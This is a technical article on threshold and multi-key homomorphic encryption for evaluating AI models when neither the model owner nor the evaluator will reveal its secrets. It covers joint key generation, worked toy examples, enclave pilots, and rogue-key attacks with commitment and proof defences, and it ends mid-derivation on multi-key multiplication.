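# Threshold and multi-key homomorphic encryption for joint control over released AI evaluation results

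## What does splitting the decryption key achieve when a model is tested in secret?

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that it cannot read. The computer adds and multiplies encrypted values, called ciphertexts. Whoever holds the secret key can then decrypt the result and get what the same arithmetic would have given on the original numbers. In a threshold scheme, several parties create one joint public key, and each keeps a share of the matching secret key. Decryption requires a set number of shares. If there are two parties and both shares are required, neither can decrypt without the other.

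One use for such a scheme is testing an AI model when its owner and the evaluator do not trust each other. The owner will not share the weights, the learned numbers from which anyone could run a copy of the model, and the evaluator, perhaps a government institute or an auditing firm, will not share its test questions and answers. Both want a score. They could encrypt the weights and questions under one ordinary public key and run the test on the ciphertexts, but whoever held the secret key could read everything. Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, makes this point about medical sites that pool encrypted statistics. A coordinator with the only key may be programmed to decrypt only the total, but the cryptography does not stop it from decrypting any single site's contribution.

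### Why both sides have secrets

The owner has familiar reasons for secrecy, since weights are expensive to produce and governments increasingly treat their theft as a security matter. The evaluator's reasons have had less attention. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argued that outside testing of proprietary models cannot work well unless it protects both parties, and defined the problem. The model owner M and the evaluator E each have a private set, P_M and P_E, of things to keep from the other, and a required set, R_M and R_E, of things they need from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M overlaps R_E and P_E overlaps R_M. The second overlap is less obvious, since an owner has no direct need to read the evaluator's questions. But the owner may want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and watching the evaluator work would expose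 the questions.

A test set loses its value once it slips into training data, because the model may then recall the answers instead of working them out. Questions about cyberattacks can be dangerous in themselves. A model's owner who knows the metric can also tune for it, as Volkswagen did when it fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) proves that for any finite test of a task with infinitely many possible inputs, some model gets every test item right and everything else wrong. A score is therefore good evidence of wider ability only if the model's maker did not build to the test. The paper proposes computing the score by secure multi-party computation, a family of protocols in which parties calculate a joint result and learn nothing else about each other's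 inputs. Homomorphic encryption with a split key is one way to build such a protocol.

Most outside evaluators reach a proprietary model through an interface that the owner runs, so the owner's servers receive every question in plain text. Some owners promise to retain nothing, but the evaluator cannot check this. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, totaling about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

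Bucknall and colleagues consider the objections that secret tests escape public scrutiny and that a model's owner who knows the method can help the evaluator test better. Anthropic made the second point after an early audit of one of its models. In response, Bucknall and colleagues propose accrediting evaluators and giving them deeper access to the model. Both objections have some force against secret methods but much less against a secret question set, because the questions are useful only until the model is exposed to them.

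### The enclave trials

The nearest practical precedent used secure hardware rather than homomorphic encryption. In 2024 Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran an evaluation inside a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its working memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The enclave also issues a signed certificate of the software it is running. Each organisation kept its asset on its own server alongside a mock version. A researcher could write the test code against the mocks, and the real assets moved to the enclave only after both organisations had read and approved that code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the certificates proved the enclave ran only what both had approved.

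The test used public stand-ins for secret assets, with GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model and five rows of the CAMEL Biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. Beers and Toner estimate that the run took under two hours once the model and data were in place. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the partners' own account by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, gives a more exact and much shorter time of 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the computation with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, executing the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The running time means little with only five questions, but it is notable that reaching agreement between people took nearly all of the half-hour. The evaluator could also see the model's architecture, which would be unacceptable for a commercial model.

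In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still listed significant efficiency improvements as a condition for using this technique on frontier models. By August, Google DeepMind had put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, through confidential tests in an enclave, as Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The prompts came from the benchmark consortium MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls this the milestone that the 2024 trial missed, because this time both organisations' assets were confidential. NIST, the US standards institute, is separately collaborating with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides.

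An enclave keeps its users' data private unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that in its pilot Google owned the model, operated the cloud and ran the service that verified the enclave's certificate. The evaluators also could not inspect all of Gemini's code, because some of it was proprietary. AVERI, the auditing institute that ran the MLCommons prompts, knew about the uninspected code and accepted the set-up, but the evaluators still relied partly on Google to protect their data from Google. With homomorphic encryption, they would not have to trust the chip maker or the cloud operator to keep the data secret. They would rely on a mathematical assumption instead, and the test would require far more computation.

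### Ciphertexts and their noise

In ordinary public-key encryption anyone can encrypt with the public key, and only the secret key decrypts. Homomorphic schemes keep this arrangement and add evaluation keys, further public keys that let a computer multiply and rotate encrypted data without being able to decrypt it. The basic ciphertext is a pair (a, b) with

b = a·s + Δm + e (mod q).

Here m is the message and s is the secret key. The value a is random and public, but only someone with s can compute the product a·s, which masks the message. All arithmetic wraps around at the modulus q, as hours do on a clock. The small random error e is the ciphertext noise, and multiplying the message by the scaling factor Δ keeps it distinguishable from that noise.

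In a toy case, let q = 1000, Δ = 100 and s = 7. To encrypt m = 4, draw a = 312 and e = 3. The mask is 312 × 7 = 2184, which wraps to 184, so b = 184 + 400 + 3 = 587. The key holder subtracts the mask, gets 403, divides by 100 and rounds 4.03 to 4. A second ciphertext, (645, 710), encrypts 2 with an error of −5. Adding the two pairs entry by entry requires no key and gives (957, 297). The new mask is 699. Subtracting it leaves 598 after wrapping, and dividing by 100 gives 5.98, which rounds to 6, the sum of the two messages.

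In real schemes these symbols stand for polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and one ciphertext carries many numbers at once. The noise provides the security by making the search for s a problem called ring learning with errors, for which nobody has published an efficient method. Without the noise, anyone who knew a few messages could solve for s with school algebra.

The same noise limits the computation, because rounding recovers the message only while the error stays below about half of Δ. For BFV, one of the exact schemes, Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2026), in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, give the condition for a fresh ciphertext. Messages are integers modulo t, Δ is q/t rounded down, and decryption is correct if

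(2n + 1)·B < q/(2t) − t/2,

where n is the number of coefficients and B the largest error in any of them. The factor 2n + 1 appears because public-key encryption multiplies two error polynomials by polynomials with n small coefficients and then adds a third error as it stands.

Computation increases the noise. Addition adds the errors, and multiplication increases them more. The product of Δm₁ + e₁ and Δm₂ + e₂, divided by Δ, is Δm₁m₂ plus m₁e₂ + m₂e₁ and a small remainder, so each error is multiplied by the other message. The parties must therefore choose parameters that support a certain multiplicative depth, the number of multiplications that can be done in sequence. *SoK* (2025) calls schemes with a depth fixed in advance "levelled" and those without a bound "fully homomorphic". Schemes usually get past this bound by bootstrapping, a computationally intensive operation that reduces the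 noise in a ciphertext.

BFV and BGV compute on integers and TFHE on bits. All three remove the noise at decryption, so a correct result is exact. CKKS computes on real numbers and never separates the noise from the message, so decryption returns about m + e/Δ, where m is the message, e the noise and Δ the scaling factor. The result is accurate only to a certain number of digits, but that is often enough. Narasimhan fitted a survival model in 112 encrypted rounds under threshold CKKS and matched the unencrypted calculation to within 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, although each round used only one level of depth and a language model needs a great many. CKKS suits a neural network's weights, which are real numbers, while an exact scheme better suits a count of correct answers, which is an integer.

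### From joint key to score

Suppose the evaluator has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The two parties first agree on the scheme, its parameters and the scoring rule. The owner then generates a key share s₁, and the evaluator generates a key share s₂. By exchanging public messages, they build a public key that matches the secret key s = s₁ + s₂, which neither of them ever computes. They also generate the evaluation keys jointly. The evaluator encrypts its questions and answers under the joint public key.

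*HE-OFT* (2026), which describes a system for fine-tuning models on encrypted data, says that a joint key differs from a single key only in key generation and decryption, so the computation between those steps is ordinary homomorphic encryption. The computer runs the model on each encrypted question and obtains four encrypted numbers, one per option. Picking the largest is awkward because the arithmetic schemes offer only additions and multiplications, from which comparisons must be built. *HE-OFT* arranges the comparisons as a knockout tournament, so four options take two rounds instead of the three needed for a one-by-one search. The computer then compares the model's choice with the encrypted correct answer and produces an encrypted 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. Rajore and colleagues write the accuracy as the sum of these bits divided by the number of questions. The number of questions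 is not secret here, so the parties need to decrypt only the sum. The ciphertext that holds this sum is the score ciphertext.

The score ciphertext is a pair (a, b). To decrypt it, the owner computes a·s₁ and the evaluator computes a·s₂. Each adds flooding noise, a large random error that keeps this partial decryption from revealing its key share, and sends the result to be combined. Subtracting both results from b leaves Δm plus noise, and rounding gives the score, say 143 correct answers out of 200. Threshold schemes can also serve larger groups. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) describes a scheme in which any T of N parties can decrypt; here, T and N are both two. After the test, the same parties can use their keys again on other ciphertexts.

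### Who does the computing

The model owner can run the computation on its own machines, with its weights in plaintext and the evaluator's questions encrypted. This is the usual setting for private inference, and *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) assumes it. Much of the work is then multiplying a plaintext matrix by an encrypted one, which *Fast Plaintext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication from Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) aims to speed up. Multiplying two ciphertexts takes substantially more computation, and the product is larger until a further step shrinks it.

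In this arrangement, splitting the key means that each decryption needs the owner's consent. An ordinary key held by the evaluator would already hide the questions from the owner, and the weights would stay in the owner's building. Consent matters because outputs can reveal weights. Narasimhan recovered all five parameters of a small linear model, to the limit of CKKS precision, with five well-chosen queries whose answers the key holder was free to decrypt. A language model is a much harder target, but an owner has reason to prefer that the evaluator read one total rather than thousands of raw outputs.

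The evaluator can instead run the model itself, using weights that the owner has encrypted. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe an evaluator who tests a model without ever seeing its parameters, but add that the technology was "far from being ready to use in modern LLMs". One reason is that although the questions are in plaintext, the first layer's output is encrypted. From the second layer on, the evaluator must multiply encrypted weights by encrypted intermediate values, which takes more computation than multiplying them by plaintext. The evaluator also has to know the model's architecture to know which operations to run. If the evaluator held the whole decryption key, it could decrypt its copy of the weights, and if the owner held it, the evaluator would have to trust the owner's report of the score. Splitting the key prevents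 the evaluator from decrypting the weights alone, but lets it combine the partial decryptions of the score itself.

Alternatively, a third party, such as a cloud company, can run the computation with both the weights and the questions encrypted. *Prismo* (2025) describes an untrusted server that learns neither the data nor the model, and a client who decrypts the results with its own private key. If the weights are encrypted under that same key, the client could decrypt them if it obtained the ciphertexts, which a careless or bribed server could supply. Under a joint key, the server and one party together would still lack a share needed to decrypt the weights. The server in *HE-OFT* holds the joint public key, the evaluation keys and the ciphertexts, which let it compute but not decrypt. The parties still have to trust it to run the right computation and to stay online.

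### What the two shares promise

Splitting the key is meant to ensure that neither the model owner nor the evaluator can decrypt alone, no matter who runs the computation. Narasimhan makes this conditional on the parties following the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from what they see. A party that deviates can send a malformed partial decryption and corrupt the result without raising an error. The key shares must also sit on separate machines under separate control. In Narasimhan's demonstrations, all the parties run inside a single session of the statistics program R, where one party's code could reach another's share.

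The two key shares that decrypt the score can also decrypt the encrypted questions, any encrypted weights, or the model's answer to a single question. Each party therefore protects its secrets by refusing to apply its share to any ciphertext other than the score.

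## How is a joint key made without anyone holding the whole of it?

In lattice encryption, the sum of two public keys is also a public key, and its secret key is the sum of the two secret keys. Each party can therefore make an ordinary key pair by itself, publish the public key and keep the secret key as its share. Adding the public keys gives the joint public key, and nobody has to add the secret keys. *Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (Asharov, Jain and colleagues, 2012) describes a threshold scheme for fully homomorphic encryption built on this property. *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Mouchet, 2023) adapts it to the polynomial rings of BFV, BGV and CKKS, in a form that Mouchet and colleagues first published in 2021.

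### Adding two public keys

The owner and the evaluator begin by agreeing on a public random value a, which neither may choose alone. A hash function can supply it, as Passelègue, in *Concerning Lattice-Based Cryptography, and other matters*, notes. Each party i then picks a small random secret sᵢ and a small random error eᵢ, and publishes

bᵢ = −a·sᵢ + eᵢ (mod q).

Recovering sᵢ from a and bᵢ is the ring-learning-with-errors problem, so publishing bᵢ is safe. The sum of the two published values is

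b₁ + b₂ = −a·(s₁ + s₂) + (e₁ + e₂),

which is a public key for s = s₁ + s₂. The minus sign is a convention. With it, the key holders remove the mask from a ciphertext by adding a·s, where the earlier toy example subtracted it.

That example used q = 1000 and s = 7. Suppose s is split into s₁ = 3 for the owner and s₂ = 4 for the evaluator, and the agreed a is 312. With an error of 2, the owner publishes −936 + 2, which wraps to 66. With an error of −1, the evaluator publishes −1248 − 1, which wraps to 751. The joint public key is (312, 66 + 751) = (312, 817). To encrypt the message 4, anyone can multiply both halves by a small random number, say 2, add errors of −1 and 2 to them, and add 400 to the second half. The result is (623, 36). To decrypt it, the owner computes 3 × 623 and the evaluator computes 4 × 623. Adding both to 36 gives 4397, which wraps to 397 and rounds to 4 after division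 by 100, so the message is recovered without the number 7 ever having to be on anyone's machine.

It matters who chooses a. If the owner could set a = 100, the evaluator would publish −400 − 1, and the owner could read off the 4. A constant like that is easy to spot, but someone could also construct an a that looks random and hides a trapdoor, so both parties need to see how a was chosen.

Mouchet's security proof holds for any number of parties, even if all but one pool what they know, so the protocol protects each of two parties from the other. The proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol.

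### Keys for multiplying and rotating

The joint public key is enough to encrypt and to add. Multiplication needs more, because the product of two ciphertexts depends on the square of the secret key. A ciphertext (a, b) hides its message in b + a·s, and a second ciphertext (A, B) hides its own in B + A·s. Multiplying the two expressions gives

bB + (aB + bA)·s + aA·s².

The product therefore has three parts instead of two, and decrypting it requires s² as well as s. To get back to two parts, the computer uses a relinearisation key, which is in effect an encryption of s² under s. This lets it replace the s² term with an ordinary ciphertext without learning s.

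The square of a joint key s = s₁ + s₂ is s² = s₁² + 2s₁s₂ + s₂². Each party can square its own share, but neither can compute the cross term alone. In outline, the parties solve this in two rounds. They first add encryptions of their shares to get an encryption of s. Each then multiplies that encryption by its own share, and adding the results gives s times an encryption of s, which is an encryption of s².

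In detail, Mouchet's protocol uses a fresh public a and gives each party a second small secret uᵢ, which serves as a temporary mask. In the first round each party publishes

xᵢ = −uᵢ·a + sᵢ·w + noise and yᵢ = sᵢ·a + noise.

Here x, y and u are sums over the parties. In the second round each party publishes sᵢ·x + noise and (uᵢ − sᵢ)·y + noise. These add up to s·x + (u − s)·y + noise. The terms in u cancel up to noise, leaving s²·w − s·y + noise. Paired with y, this is an encryption of s²·w under s, since adding s·y gives s²·w + noise.

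The factor w is there to limit noise. The computer has to multiply the relinearisation key by aA, which can be as large as q, and doing this directly would multiply the noise in the key by the same amount. The computer therefore breaks aA into small digits and uses a separate piece of the key, with its own w, for each digit position.

Asharov and colleagues had a two-round method in which each party hides its second message by adding a public-key encryption of zero. Mouchet's version omits that encryption and so produces a less noisy key. In both, the joint public key is ready after one round, so the evaluator can encrypt its questions during the second round. Later protocols avoid the second round, but Passelègue reports that the evaluation keys they produce have an unusual form and slow down the computation.

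Rotation keys are easier to make. A computer adds up numbers that sit side by side in a ciphertext, such as 200 marks, by rotating them. A rotated ciphertext decrypts only under a correspondingly rotated secret key, so the rotation key must be an encryption of rotated s under s. Rotating the shares and then adding them gives the same result as adding and then rotating, with no cross term. Each party therefore publishes one masked message containing its own rotated share, and the sum of these messages is the rotation key. The parties repeat this for every distance by which the computation rotates. A single key for rotating by one place would be enough in principle, but the computer would have to apply it repeatedly to rotate further.

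### Building the key in a chain

The parties above publish their parts in parallel, but parties can also build the key in sequence. In Narasimhan's three-site example, which runs on the OpenFHE library, site 1 generates an ordinary key pair and sends the public key to site 2. Site 2 feeds it into a library function, which returns an extended public key and a secret share that stays at site 2. Site 3 does the same with the extended key, and the public key it gets back is the joint key for all three sites.

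In the notation above, site 2 takes a and b₁ from the key it receives and passes on b₁ + b₂. The final sum is the same as before, but the order now gives some sites more influence. The value a comes from site 1's key pair, so site 1 could plant a trapdoor. The last site sees everything that came before and hands over the final sum. This could matter a good deal between a model owner and an evaluator, though it makes no difference among hospitals that trust each other to run the code as written.

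### Dealers, shared lines and general protocols

*PANTHERIA* (Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a submission to NIST's call for threshold schemes, lists plain addition as one of four ways to generate the keys. The simplest alternative is a trusted dealer, who makes a normal key pair, splits the secret key, hands out the pieces and deletes the original. This gives the best keys for the least work, but the dealer has seen the whole secret key, and neither the owner nor the evaluator can check that the dealer deleted it.

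A third method combines addition with Shamir sharing, which lets a chosen number of parties decrypt when others are missing. To share a secret among three people so that any two can recover it, a dealer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each person the height of the line at a different point. Any two people can work out the line from their heights, but a single height is compatible with every possible secret, so one person alone learns nothing. For example, with the secret 7, a random slope of 20 and arithmetic modulo the prime 101, the heights at 1, 2 and 3 are 27, 47 and 67. The first two people recover the secret as 2 × 27 − 47 = 7, and the last two as 3 × 47 − 2 × 67 = 7. For a higher threshold, the dealer replaces the line with a curve of higher degree.

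The parties don't need a dealer if each shares its own secret in this way. Each of three parties picks sᵢ, draws a line through it and privately sends the other two their heights. Each then adds the heights it holds, including its own. The sum of three lines is a line, and it crosses the axis at s₁ + s₂ + s₃, so the totals are two-out-of-three shares of the joint key. The parties need private channels for this, whereas in plain addition every message can be public.

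Asharov and colleagues use the same technique to protect against dropouts. If a party drops out partway, a majority of the parties can reconstruct its share and finish. With only two parties, a majority is both of them, so this protection requires a third. That third party could then decrypt together with either of the others, so choosing who holds the share requires care. The weights in the recovery formula, such as 2 and −1, also multiply any noise that the parties add to their partial decryptions. Passelègue shows that the parties can avoid this if they know beforehand who will take part, because each can then apply its weight before adding noise. Otherwise the modulus must grow to make room for the multiplied noise. The increase is large for hundreds of parties but should be minor for three.

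The remaining method is general multiparty computation, in which the parties jointly run the ordinary key-generation algorithm on secret-shared data and receive only their shares of the result. This could produce exactly the keys that a dealer would, but it takes a lot of work. In *Ajax*, Hu, Liang and colleagues call even drawing the random errors this way "prohibitively expensive", because the errors must follow a bell-shaped distribution.

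Current open-source libraries use two methods, plain addition and addition combined with Shamir sharing. Both are vulnerable to cheating, and both produce a sum of keys that is not quite a normal key. The difference matters most in CKKS bootstrapping, whose depth depends on how many coefficients of the secret key are non-zero. Fast implementations switch temporarily to a very sparse key, with perhaps 32 non-zero coefficients out of 65,536, but when many parties each pick a sparse key, the sum is no longer sparse. For 32 parties, Passelègue estimates that throughput would fall by at least 71%. The owner and the evaluator should lose much less, because two keys with 32 non-zero coefficients each add up to one with about 64, but a language model may need a lot of bootstrapping.

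Passelègue and colleagues avoid this with a method that borrows from the general approach without most of its overhead. The parties make a temporary joint key by plain addition and use it to encrypt random bits. A computer combines the encrypted bits and samples a sparse key from them under encryption, so nobody sees the result. The parties decrypt this result into shares and build their permanent keys from them. In the variant they implemented, which takes four rounds, the heaviest step for 32 parties took a little over five minutes on one processor thread, or just over two seconds on a consumer graphics card. That step uses no secrets, so a rented server could do it. Computation with the finished keys runs as fast as with a single-owner key and loses less than two bits of precision.

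### Noise and running time

The errors in a joint key add up along with the secrets. For BFV, Mouchet bounds the noise of a fresh ciphertext by B·(2nN + 1), where N is the number of parties, n the number of coefficients and B the largest error one party draws. Setting N = 1 gives the single-key bound quoted earlier. With two parties, such as an owner and an evaluator, the noise roughly doubles, which uses about one extra bit of the modulus and is hardly a concern. Groups of dozens would need larger parameters.

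Hu and colleagues reduce this growth in *Ajax*, a 2026 scheme for the bitwise family to which TFHE belongs. In plain addition everyone can see each bᵢ, so each one needs enough error to be secure by itself. In *Ajax* the parties Shamir-share their errors and reveal only the sum. If at most t of n parties collude, they don't know the errors of the other n − t, so only the combined variance of those errors has to reach the required level. Each party can then draw an error with 1/(n − t) of the usual variance. The total variance grows by a factor of max(0.038n, 2) instead of n, which for 21 parties means 2 instead of 21. The 0.038n term appears because a computer cannot accurately sample a bell curve that is too narrow, and it exceeds 2 at a little more than 50 parties.

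Generating a full set of keys over a fast local network took 17.6 seconds with 3 parties and 91.9 seconds with 21. Each party used its own cloud machine with eight virtual processors. On a network with a tenth of the bandwidth and a hundred times the delay, the times rose to 218.6 and 908.0 seconds. Nearly all the traffic was for the bootstrapping key. The parties generate the keys once and then reuse them, so even a quarter of an hour is tolerable.

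Unfortunately the method does not help two rivals. *Ajax*'s key generation requires a majority of honest parties, and with n = 2 that allows for no dishonest party at all. The saving would vanish anyway. If one of two parties may be working against the other, then n − t = 1, and each must supply the full error by itself. A neutral third participant would bring the scheme within its assumptions, provided that no two of the three collude and all of them follow the protocol. (*Ajax* also decrypts without flooding noise, and there it does tolerate all but one of the decrypting parties being curious.)

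### The party that moves last

Everything so far relies on both parties following the instructions. Suppose that the evaluator does not, and that it waits for the owner to publish b₁ before publishing anything. It makes a complete key pair of its own, with secret s′ and public value b′ = −a·s′ + e′, and then publishes

b₂ = b′ − b₁.

The joint public key is b₁ + b₂ = b′, so the owner's contribution cancels out and the evaluator can decrypt everything alone, including the model's weights if the test runs on encrypted weights. An owner who contributed last could do the same and read the test questions as they arrived.

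In the toy example, the owner has published 66. The evaluator picks s′ = 5 and e′ = 2, which gives b′ = 442, and publishes 442 − 66 = 376. The two published values sum to 442, and 5 is the complete secret key for that sum. The owner cannot tell that 376 is irregular, because in a real scheme an honest b₂ would look just as random.

The evaluator can also hide the fraud during decryption if it again sends its message last. For a ciphertext (a, b), the owner sends a·s₁ plus flooding noise. The evaluator subtracts that message from a·s′ and sends the difference. The two messages add up to a·s′, so the score comes out correctly and both sides appear to have been needed. If the evaluator had to go first, the joint result would be garbage because the evaluator does not know s₁, but by then it could already have decrypted whatever it wanted.

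The evaluation keys do not expose the cheat if the evaluator can also send its messages last when those keys are made, even though the keys have to match the public key and the evaluator does not know the share it is supposed to be using. The second round of Mouchet's protocol ends with a public sum. The evaluator knows y and the owner's messages, so it can choose its own messages to make the total s′²·w − s′·y + noise, which is a valid relinearisation key for s′. The same subtraction works for a rotation key, which is also a public sum. If the owner sent its messages last in these rounds, the evaluator could not subtract them because it would not have seen them yet. Keys made for some other secret would then fail to match b′, and a trial multiplication would return nonsense. But detecting the cheat this way requires a deliberate test and a fixed order of messages, and the protocol specifies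 neither.

Generating the relinearisation key gives a dishonest party another way to attack. In the second round, the owner publishes s₁·x + noise, where s₁ is its key share and x is the sum of the first-round messages. This is safe when x looks random, but an evaluator that sends its first-round message last can choose it so that x is a large constant. For example, if the owner's share is 3, x is 100 and the noise is 2, the owner publishes 3 × 100 + 2 = 302, and anyone can see that the share is 3. The attack can reveal the owner's entire key share even if the public key was made honestly. An owner who checked x would notice the constant, but the protocol doesn't require this check.

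None of this contradicts the security proofs, which assume that the parties follow the protocol. In the chained version, the first of these attacks needs no subtraction, because the last party passes on b′ as the finished key. Narasimhan says that the R packages built on this method lack the committed key generation needed to protect against parties who deviate.

The same kind of attack occurs outside lattice cryptography. Sigma Prime, a security firm, describes a "rogue key" attack on two other distributed key-generation protocols that could give an attacker the whole shared secret. The attack works because the protocols don't bind participants to their contributions until enough other participants have verified them.

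### Commitments and proofs

The parties can prevent this by committing to their messages before seeing each other's. Before each round, each party publishes a commitment, such as a cryptographic hash of its message and some random padding. They reveal the messages only after both commitments are published, and each checks the other's message against its commitment. The evaluator must therefore choose b₂ before seeing b₁. Because the owner's b₁ looks uniformly random, its sum with any number fixed in advance does too, so the evaluator cannot steer the sum towards a key it knows. Commitments in the first relinearisation round likewise prevent the evaluator from steering x to a constant.

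Commitments add one exchange per round, but they don't fit the chained version, where the second party cannot compute anything until it has the first party's key. To use them, the owner and the evaluator would have to agree on the value *a* separately and publish their parts in parallel. Commitments also don't ensure that a message is well formed, so a party could commit to a meaningless number and leave both sides with keys that do not work.

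Asharov and colleagues require proofs instead. With every message, a party gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other side of a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. The exact statement is important here. It would not be enough to prove that some small secret and small error exist that explain b₂, because the cheating evaluator's message satisfies that too:

b′ − b₁ = −a·(s′ − s₁) + (e′ − e₁).

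The difference between two small secrets, or between two small errors, is also small. In the toy case, an honest evaluator with share 2 and error 0 would also have published 376. But the cheating evaluator does not know s′ − s₁, because it does not know s₁. The proof must therefore show that the party knows its secret and error. Cryptographers call this a proof of knowledge.

With such proofs, the order of messages matters much less. Asharov and colleagues prove that even if an attacker sees the honest public key before choosing its own, encryptions under the sum of the two keys still look random to it, as long as it knows a secret and a short error that produce its key. This requires whoever encrypts to add extra noise to mask any peculiarity in the attacker's part of the key. They also show that the parties don't have to flip coins jointly to ensure that everyone's secrets are random, because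 a party that chooses its own secret badly doesn't endanger the others.

The proofs have to cover the evaluation keys as well. This is manageable because x and y are public by the second round, so each message is then a linear function of the party's secrets plus a small error. Asharov and colleagues construct proofs for statements of this sort and combine them to show that a party behaved honestly throughout. With their basic proofs, a party whose error is very small can prove only that the error is below some larger bound, so the scheme's parameters have to allow for an error of that larger size.

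Neither remedy stops a party that dislikes the emerging key from quitting and demanding a restart. By doing this repeatedly, it can bias the key slightly. Katz's *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* shows that for keys based on discrete logarithms, an older kind of public-key cryptography, no one-round protocol can produce an unbiased key, whatever the parties set up beforehand. More rounds can fix this if most of the parties are honest. With only two parties, the practical damage seems small, since either can refuse to take part in the test anyway and repeated restarts would look suspicious.

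There has been more progress for groups than for pairs. *Robust Multiparty Computation from RLWE* gives a version of BFV that generates its keys, including the relinearisation key, even when t out of 2t + 1 parties are malicious, so it tolerates one cheat among three parties but none among two. Alexandru (2023), in the NIST workshop talk *Building blocks for Threshold FHE*, said that standardising actively secure schemes should start with key generation. In January 2026 the PANTHERIA team was still only considering a particular proof system for that step, and the open-source implementations it surveyed all assumed passive security. A model owner and an evaluator who used one of these libraries today would have to add the commitments or proofs themselves.

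## What changes if each party keeps its own key?

The attacks on joint key generation work because both parties encrypt under a public key that is the sum of contributions from each side. A multi-key scheme has no such sum. The owner makes an ordinary key pair and encrypts its weights under its own public key, and the evaluator does the same with its questions. Neither needs to know who the other is. A computer can still calculate on both sets of ciphertexts together, and decrypting a result that combines them requires both secret keys. The set-up is simpler, but the ciphertexts are larger and multiplication is slower.

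### From NTRU to packed ciphertexts

Multi-key encryption began in 2012 as an idea for cloud computing. *On-the-Fly Multiparty Computation on the Cloud via Multikey Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (López-Alt, Tromer and Vaikuntanathan, 2014), the full version of the original paper, describes users who upload encrypted data and go offline. The cloud later picks a function and a group of users, does the computation alone, and contacts those users only to decrypt the result. The users therefore approve the function and the choice of whose data to include only after the computation is done.

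Their scheme builds on NTRU, a lattice cryptosystem from the 1990s in which the key holder decrypts by multiplying the ciphertext by a secret polynomial f. The product of a ciphertext under f₁ and one under f₂ decrypts with f₁f₂, so ciphertexts under different keys can be combined without special preparation. But the key needed for decryption depends on the calculation. If the calculation multiplies in the owner's data three times and the evaluator's twice, decrypting the result requires f₁³f₂², and a relinearisation step has to reduce this to f₁f₂. López-Alt and colleagues also show that any fully homomorphic scheme can handle a constant number of keys, so the two-party case was feasible and the open question was how efficient it could be.

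The NTRU scheme needed a less standard security assumption than learning with errors, and there was no obvious quick way for the parties to decrypt under a product of keys. *Two Round Multiparty Computation via Multi-key FHE* (Mukherjee and Wichs, 2016) avoided both problems by simplifying a 2015 scheme based on learning with errors. Decrypting the owner's ciphertext with the evaluator's key gives the right message plus a mask, which depends on the two public keys and on the randomness the owner used to encrypt. The owner therefore publishes that randomness in encrypted form. Once the evaluator's public key is available, the computer uses it and the encrypted randomness to build an extra block of ciphertext that cancels the mask.

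The parties can then decrypt in one round by adding up partial decryptions. The whole protocol takes two rounds, one for sending encrypted inputs and one for decrypting. The threshold protocol of Asharov and colleagues takes three, because its parties must first make a joint key. The newer scheme's weakness is its large ciphertexts. Each is a matrix that encrypts a single bit, and with two keys the matrix doubles in height and width.

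These early schemes based on learning with errors also needed every key before the computation began. *Multi-Key FHE from LWE, Revisited* (Peikert and Shiehian, 2016) removed that restriction, so a new party can join a computation already under way. *Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption from TFHE* (Chen, Chillotti and Song, 2019) introduced a version of TFHE whose ciphertexts grow only linearly with the number of parties, but it still works bit by bit. *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2019) added multi-key versions of BFV and CKKS, which pack thousands of numbers into each ciphertext and are the most relevant to testing a neural network.

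### How two keys share a ciphertext

In the BFV and CKKS versions, the owner's ciphertext is a pair (c₀, c₁) that decrypts as c₀ + c₁·s₁, where s₁ is now the owner's complete secret key rather than a share. The evaluator's ciphertext is a similar pair under s₂. Before combining them, the computer gives both the same shape by adding a zero in the place that belongs to the other party's key. Every ciphertext then has the form (c₀, c₁, c₂) and decrypts as

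c₀ + c₁·s₁ + c₂·s₂.

This example uses the earlier toy numbers, q = 1000, Δ = 100, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 4. The owner encrypts 2 as (265, 312), because 265 + 3 × 312 = 1201, which wraps to 201. The evaluator encrypts 4 as (818, 645), because 818 + 4 × 645 = 3398, which wraps to 398. The padded ciphertexts are (265, 312, 0) and (818, 0, 645), and their sum is (83, 312, 645). Decrypting the sum gives 83 + 3 × 312 + 4 × 645 = 3599, which wraps to 599. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 6.

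Multiplication is harder. If the padded ciphertexts are (c₀, c₁, 0) and (C₀, 0, C₂), the product of their decryption formulas is

c₀C₀ + c₁C₀·s₁ + c₀C₂·s₂ + c₁C₂·s₁s₂.

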